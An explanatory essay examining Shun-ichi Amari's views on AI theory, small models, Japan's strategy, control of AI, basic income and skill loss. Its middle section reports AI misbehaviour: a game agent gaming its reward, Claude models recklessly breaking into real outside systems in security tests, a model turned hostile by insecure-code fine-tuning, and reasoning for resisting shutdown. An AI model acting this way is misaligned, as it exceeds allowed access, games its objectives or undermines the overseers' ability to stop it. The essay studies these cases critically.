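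Amari also warns that increasing quantity sometimes produces an unpredictable change in quality, known as emergence, according to the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media in *日本AI發展避開規模戰 甘利俊一倡「理論」為核心* (2026) ("Japan's AI development avoids the battle over scale; Shun-ichi Amari advocates theory as its core"). Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps in AI models' abilities come from the way researchers score the answers. If an answer has ten parts and all must be right, a model that gets each part right 70% of the time succeeds in 3% of cases. At 90% it succeeds in 35%, and at 99% in 90%, even though the underlying skill has improved smoothly. That makes emergence less mysterious, but someone who sees only the final scores could still be surprised.

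### Small models and Japan's chances

Amari bases his advice to Japan on his view that AI theory lags behind practice. In 2018 he said that the country's AI budget was one or two orders of magnitude smaller than its competitors' and smaller than Google's alone. He called it absurd to tell scientists to copy Google or to give up basic research. In the 2025 essay he argued that if theory showed why AI works so well, much smaller networks ought to perform about as well and use little enough power to run on individual production sites. He thinks Japan should specialise in this sort of theory and technology.

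Understanding how large networks work may not make it possible to build smaller ones. Theory might show that large networks need their size, as the model with ten thermometers did. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found in *Knowledge Capacity Scaling Laws* (2024) that language models store at most about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter. If that limit is general, a small model cannot store as many facts as a large one, however well its designers understand it, and will have to look up the rest.

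Small models have nevertheless improved quickly. In *Densing Law of LLMs*, Chaojun Xiao and colleagues (2025) estimated that the number of parameters needed for a given level of performance halves about every three and a half months. In *Less is More*, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) trained a network with only 7 million parameters that solved 45% of a set of visual puzzles, more than many language models thousands of times its size. The network could solve only the kinds of puzzles it had trained on.

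Amari was right that smaller networks could do far more, but theory has contributed little to this so far. Much of the progress has come from better data, better engineering and copying from large models. DeepSeek tried two ways of teaching mathematics to a model with 32 billion parameters. The model solved 47% of the problems in a competition after learning by trial and error, and 73% after learning from answers written by DeepSeek's much larger R1. The second method requires someone to build a large model first. Japan can still benefit because DeepSeek lets anyone download R1, but it would depend on others continuing to publish such models.

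Muon, a newer training method that follows an idea related to Amari's natural gradient, is a counterexample. It limits how much each training step can change the output of each layer. Researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot reported in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025) that it needed about half the computation of the usual method. The finished network is no smaller, but the saving in training suggests that mathematical ideas about learning can replace some spending.

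Large models also keep an advantage in long tasks. A model that gets 99% of its steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Akshit Sinha and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models carried out far more steps correctly, even when small ones were almost perfect at a single step. A small gain in accuracy can therefore be worth a lot of money to a company that wants AI to work alone for hours. Amari's small networks look much more promising for a sensor or a machine tool, the use he has in mind.

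Japanese policy has moved partly towards Amari's views. The science ministry (MEXT) draft *AI for Science の推進に向けた基本的な戦略方針について* (2026) ("On the basic strategic policy for promoting AI for Science") includes stronger basic research on AI itself. It also lists precision manufacturing and unwritten workplace know-how as Japanese strengths. Amari's 2019 slides similarly recommended contact with workplaces, including small firms. But most of the draft is about using AI throughout science, and it also stresses supercomputers and data.

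Yasuo Kuniyoshi, who heads the University of Tokyo's AI centre, responds to the same disadvantage with a different plan. The journalist 森山 (2026), in *AIに「人間性」や「道徳」は宿るか、東大・國吉氏が語るフィジカルAIの未来* ("Can 'humanity' and 'morality' dwell in AI?"), reports that Kuniyoshi wants Japan to compete in robots, through their bodies, mental development and humanity. The two plans could work together, because a robot has to run on limited power.

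### Whether the boom will end

On a 2019 slide about Japan's AI strategy, Amari wrote "the boom will end" (in translation). He gave no date or reason on the slide, but in his account of AI's history, both earlier booms had ended in an AI winter. In the 2025 essay, he wrote that AI was developing at a frightening speed and that nothing could stop it, with large companies fighting for dominance and governments backing them.

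Amari dropped only his prediction that the enthusiasm would fade. He had already said in 2018 that the momentum would not stop, and another of the 2019 slides has the line "technology does not stop". A boom in enthusiasm and money can end while the technology keeps improving, and Amari points out that basic techniques advanced throughout the winters. By his dating, the third boom is now about sixteen years old, while the first lasted about ten. In 2025 he blamed both winters on weak computers, and that reason no longer applies.

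Amari still doubts that scaling can improve AI indefinitely. According to Sun Media, he said in 2026 that researchers around the world expect the scaling laws to reach a limit one day, though nobody can tell when. The forecast is almost impossible to test without a date. Even if scaling does reach a limit, AI could continue to improve in other ways, as the small models have.

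## Control, work and the survival of civilisation

Amari began his 2018 lecture by saying that no amount of criticism would slow AI down, and he thought the same of gene editing. Since nobody could stop either technology, he said, society had to work out how to control both.

Gene editing is a test of that premise. Three months after the lecture, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years, and for years afterwards nobody else announced such a birth. That use of gene editing largely stopped, while doctors began using the technology to treat sickle-cell disease. Controlling a technology always means stopping somebody from using it in some way, so Amari can't mean that every use of AI is inevitable.

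AI is harder to restrain than embryo editing because companies expect profits from it and governments expect military power. But AI depends on advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print nearly all of the most advanced ones. A few governments acting together could probably slow AI down a great deal. Amari has good reason to think they won't, but that is a political judgement.

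### Whether AI could turn against people

The singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI improves itself and leaves human intelligence far behind. In 2018 Amari described a popular version in which AI takes over research and engineering, including AI development, and by 2045 no longer needs people and drives them out. The first part of this scenario, AI taking over research, has begun. The evaluation organisation METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

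Amari rejected the second part. He argued that to get rid of humanity, an AI would need a sense of mission, a conviction that the world would be better off without such fools. In his view, an AI could not learn this sense of mission, so somebody would have to design it in, and he didn't think anybody would. He regards AI as only a tool, which can run out of control only because people make it do so or because the people operating it have run out of control themselves.

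Some people would design such a mission, if only as a stunt. In April 2023 an anonymous user created ChaosGPT, a program built on a language model, and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but it was too weak to do any harm.

Amari's claim about learning matters more. In the kind of training he helped to invent, developers choose how to measure success but don't write the resulting behaviour. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The developers wanted it to race and didn't realise that they were also rewarding it for going in circles. The program found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing and catching fire. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

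More serious cases have followed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four occasions when its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error gave the models internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

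Amari could reply that people caused the incidents, because they made the configuration error and set the tasks. That is true, but people build every AI system, so by this reasoning no failure could count as evidence against his claim. His claim would then be about who is responsible for an AI's behaviour, not how likely that behaviour is. Nobody at Anthropic designed the models to be reckless, but the models were trying to complete tasks people had given them, which is very different from a mission to remove humanity.

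Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) came closer to such a mission in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The examples contained no opinions about people. Afterwards, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, and in some it asserted that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on security. Although the model only answered questions and did not carry out any plans, the results show that training can produce hostility to humanity without anyone intending it.

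According to Sun Media, Amari said in 2026 that building large models by brute force carries unforeseeable risks. If those risks cannot be foreseen, it is hard to see how he can be confident about what a network could never learn.

An AI might also harm people without aiming to. A system that books travel, runs a factory or trades shares will do its job less well if somebody switches it off, so a capable system with almost any goal has a reason to resist shutdown. Hinton has gone further, warning that AI may eventually try to manipulate and dominate people, according to slides that Japan's Ministry of Finance published.

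The word "tool" also fits AI less well than it did. Japan's governing Liberal Democratic Party wrote in its *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) ("AI White Paper 2.0") that AI has changed from a mere tool into something that acts. The party was referring to agents, systems that are given a goal and choose the steps themselves. Unlike someone using a hammer, who decides where every blow falls, a person using an agent may not see the steps until afterwards.

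For Amari's claim to survive, developers would need a reliable way to find out what a network has learned to pursue, or else a machine that lets people stop it whatever it has learned. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) worked out when a machine would have a reason to allow this in *The Off-Switch Game*. Let *U* be the value to people of something the machine might do. Suppose the machine thinks that *U* is 10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it simply goes ahead, the expected value is

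0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If it asks first, and the person knows which case is true and switches it off when the action would be harmful, the expected value is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

A machine designed to do what is good for people, but uncertain what that is, serves that aim better by leaving its off switch alone. This advantage disappears if the machine is certain what is good for people, and leaving the switch alone can be the worse choice if the person judges badly. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a trained language model has such an aim, so although AI may remain a tool, developers will have to make sure that it does.

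### Basic income and the domestication of humanity

In 2018 Amari said that AI would of course take people's jobs, because nobody needs a person to do a job that AI does better. In slides from 2019 and 2026, he added that Japan's population is shrinking and that people may move to more advanced work. Both points make the prospect less alarming for Japan, where employers already struggle to find enough workers.

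Amari strongly objects to one proposed solution: letting AI create the wealth, paying everyone a basic income and leaving people to enjoy themselves. He calls this the domestication of humanity, by which he means that people would live like farm animals, in comfort but with no say in anything. Anthropologists such as Richard Wrangham use "self-domestication" differently, for the idea that early humans became less aggressive and so better at cooperating. In the 2018 lecture, Amari predicted that domesticated people would certainly rebel, because they enjoy working and doing what they want.

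Amari objected in 2018 to the belief that handing out a basic income would be enough, but he doesn't oppose the payment itself. In 2026 he included a sufficient basic income in what he called the "optimistic scenario" (in translation). In the future he hopes for, work and play merge, and people become amateur scientists, artists, growers or athletes. These amateurs would need financial support. Charles Darwin never held a paid scientific post, and his family's money let him spend decades studying barnacles, orchids and earthworms.

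Tomohiro Inoue, an economist at Komazawa University, gives an economic reason for a basic income in *2050年の未来社会における仕事の在り方* ("How work should be in the society of 2050"). He expects AI to raise production enormously while putting many people out of work. People without wages buy less, so companies may be unable to sell what their machines can make, which could cause a deep recession with falling prices. A basic income would give people the money to buy the goods. Amari's objection is about what people do all day, so it doesn't answer Inoue's argument about whether they can afford to live.

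Finland tested a basic income in 2017 and 2018 by paying 2,000 unemployed people 560 euros a month, which they kept if they found a job. Olli Kangas and colleagues (2020) reported in *Evaluation of the Finnish Basic Income Experiment* that over a year the recipients worked about six days more than other unemployed people and were more satisfied with their lives. New rules for the unemployed came into force halfway through, so the payment may not explain the whole difference.

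In a larger American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, and 2,000 others received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues found in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that people who received $1,000 worked about 1.3 hours less per week than those who received $50, and their employment rate was 2 percentage points lower. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. There was no clear increase in education or training overall, though younger people may have studied more.

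In both trials, the money made few people idle and turned few into amateur scientists. Neither trial could properly test Amari's fear, which is about a society where hardly anybody has a job. The payments were temporary, jobs were available, and the recipients' friends and neighbours were still working.

Something like that happened in the Austrian village of Marienthal when its textile factory closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found in *Marienthal* (1933) that the unemployed villagers had much more free time but did less with it. They borrowed about half as many library books as before, even though the library had stopped charging for loans. But the villagers were also poor and anxious, and a generous basic income would presumably prevent that.

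In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022), Reshmaan Hussam and colleagues separated the effects of work from those of money by studying 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who had very few opportunities to work. One group received a weekly payment for a simple job, another received the same amount without working, and a third received neither the job nor the money. The job improved people's wellbeing substantially more than the money alone, and 66% of those who had it were willing to keep working for a while without pay. This is the best evidence for Amari's view that people need work for more than the income. The willingness to work unpaid also fits his idea of amateurs, since it suggests that the refugees valued the activity itself.

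Free time need not make people passive, but they seem to need something to do that matters to somebody. AI could make this harder to find. An amateur scientist may enjoy a problem less if a machine can solve it in a minute. The evidence from Go is mixed. Professionals now study with programs that easily beat them, as Amari mentions in his 2025 essay, and people still enjoy the game. Yet Lee Sedol, the champion who lost to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016, retired three years later and said that AI was an opponent nobody could defeat.

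Amari's farm comparison also implies a danger that he doesn't spell out, because farm animals depend completely on the farmer. Workers who dislike how their employers or government treat them can strike, but people who live on a basic income have no work to withdraw. If a few companies owned the machines, everybody else, including people with absorbing hobbies, would depend on those companies' goodwill or on a government strong enough to tax them.

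### War, inequality and the contest for supremacy

Amari's list of dangers has grown longer. In 2019 he listed war, the domination of finance by AI, inequality and the use of AI as an instrument of rule on one slide. He didn't explain what he meant by the domination of finance, but on another slide he wrote "financial system" in brackets after "robot" and called it rational. He may see financial markets as a machine that already acts without human feelings. On 6 May 2010 automated trading helped to push American share prices down by about 9% and most of the way back up within the hour, although nobody intended it.

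By 2025 Amari was writing that AI was already killing people as a military technology and that people were misusing it in countless other ways. He gave no examples, but some attack drones in the war in Ukraine use image recognition to steer the last part of their flight after jamming has cut off the pilot's signal. That image recognition rests partly on his early work and Fukushima's, but Amari does not discuss his field's part in this military use.

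He also warned in 2025 that the gap between rich and poor would grow without limit if things continued as they were. This could happen even as a country becomes richer. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which workers receive 60 in wages and company owners receive 40. If AI raises the total to 150 but cuts wages to 30, the workers lose half their income while the owners' income triples to 120. A 25% tax on the owners' income would raise 30, enough to bring the workers back to 60 and leave the owners with 90. Paying that money to the workers would be a kind of basic income, which Amari fears as a form of domestication, but it is also one of the simplest remedies for the inequality he warns about.

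On a 2026 slide, Amari added populism and the contest for supremacy in AI to his list of dangers. Neither concern was entirely new. In 2018 he had doubted the quality of political leaders in Japan and elsewhere and wondered why people supported them, and in 2025 he had mentioned the contest, mainly to explain why nobody could stop AI. The slide includes no argument for either, but the contest plausibly makes the other dangers worse, because a company or country that fears falling behind has less time for safety tests and more reason to put AI into weapons.

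The same slide, whose title mentions the collapse of civilisation, also lists "AI with a mind" without explanation. If Amari means it as a danger, he has moved away from his 2018 view that AI is only a tool.

### Thinking for oneself

Another danger on that slide is that AI will weaken people's ability to think. In the 2025 essay, Amari wrote that everyone has to learn to use AI well, but that people who believe they are in command of it may come to rely on it too much and accept its answers without question. In 2026 he distinguished people who master AI from people whom AI masters.

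Older technologies had similar effects. Satoshi Kurihara, an AI researcher at Keio University, writes in *AIによる人の変容と安全保障についての考察* (2026) ("Reflections on how AI changes people, and on security") that cars weakened people's legs and calculators weakened their arithmetic. This was usually worthwhile, because people could do more with the machines than without them. He thinks language models are different because people use them for tasks that require understanding, such as summarising. People who practise these tasks less become worse at them and need the AI more.

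Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested part of this in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics. Some had only their books and notes, some also had an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, and some had a tutor version that gave hints written with teachers' help and avoided giving the answer. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as those without AI.

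Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) found a similar effect in adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar set of programming tools. On a quiz afterwards, those who had used an AI assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for those who had worked without it. AI users who handed over the whole task generally did badly, but those who asked the assistant to explain the concepts often did well. Amari's distinction between mastering AI and being mastered by it fits this result quite well, although the group was small and people chose how to use the assistant.

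Both experiments measured how well people learned something new over a short time. Amari fears that people will lose abilities they already have, and there is less evidence for this. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who search the bowel for growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, the doctors found such growths in 28% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics could have contributed to the fall.

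Amari's remedy is education, which he says should no longer consist of passing on knowledge. In the 2026 slides he stresses the example teachers set by how they live, and solidarity with companions. He also quotes the French poet Louis Aragon, who wrote during the Second World War about the persecuted University of Strasbourg. In Amari's version, to teach is to speak of the future and to learn is to engrave hope in one's heart. The familiar Japanese translation has "hope" in place of "the future" and "sincerity" in place of "hope", so he probably quoted from memory.

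Amari goes too far in setting knowledge aside. Someone who knows nothing about a subject, such as a student who knows no mathematics, cannot tell when a chatbot has made a mistake and has to accept its answer. The Turkish experiment also suggests that schools need not solve this problem alone. Students there kept learning when the software withheld the answer, even though they had no lessons in how to use AI. A company could build its chatbot that way, but many customers would prefer one that gives them the answer.

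### A fragile civilisation

Amari said in 2018 that civilisations rise and fall, and that the present one had held on for a long time but had very weak foundations and was one step away from decline. In 2025 he called this civilisation a miracle of the universe, produced by evolution, and said that people must not destroy it.

The length of time a civilisation has lasted may say little about how soon it will fall. In *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011), Samuel Arbesman found that the lifetimes of 41 ancient empires fitted a pattern in which the risk of collapse stays the same every year, however old the empire is. They lasted about 220 years on average. With a constant risk, the chance of collapse within the next 50 years is

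1 − e^(−50/220) ≈ 0.20

for a young empire and an old one alike. Marten Scheffer and colleagues (2023) disagreed in *The Vulnerability of Aging States*. They studied a larger set of states and found that the risk rose during roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off.

Neither result is much of a guide to a civilisation that spans the world and has nuclear weapons and AI. When an ancient empire fell, its neighbours usually carried on. Countries today can help one another after a disaster, but they also depend on the same supplies of fuel, chips and food, so a failure can spread further. Amari's claim that civilisation is fragile is reasonable, but "one step away" is more a warning than a measurement of the risk.

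Amari is much less specific about what people should do. In his 2018 lecture, his 2025 essay and his slides, he asks how society can control AI but does not propose a law, an institution or a technical method for making AI safe. He does not mention Japan's first general law on AI, which passed in May 2025, three months before his essay appeared. The abstract of his Tohoku lecture that November describes dealing with AI's dangers as extremely important but does not explain how to do it, and the abstract of his Oxford lecture is about his life. He may have been more practical in person, for instance in his November 2024 lecture on how to survive in the AI era, part of Keio University's *75th Human Education Lecture Series* (2024).

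The omission is most noticeable in the April 2026 slides, which Amari presented at a symposium on AI and ethics. The symposium was part of a project of the Engineering Academy's policy committee, as the project's leader, Hideaki Koizumi, explains in *「生成AIと倫理 II」 開催趣旨* (2026) ("The purpose of 'Generative AI and ethics II'"). Education, the one remedy Amari named in the slides, could help people think for themselves and perhaps resist populism. It would do much less about weapons or the contest for supremacy, because governments would have to agree on limits and check that others kept to them.
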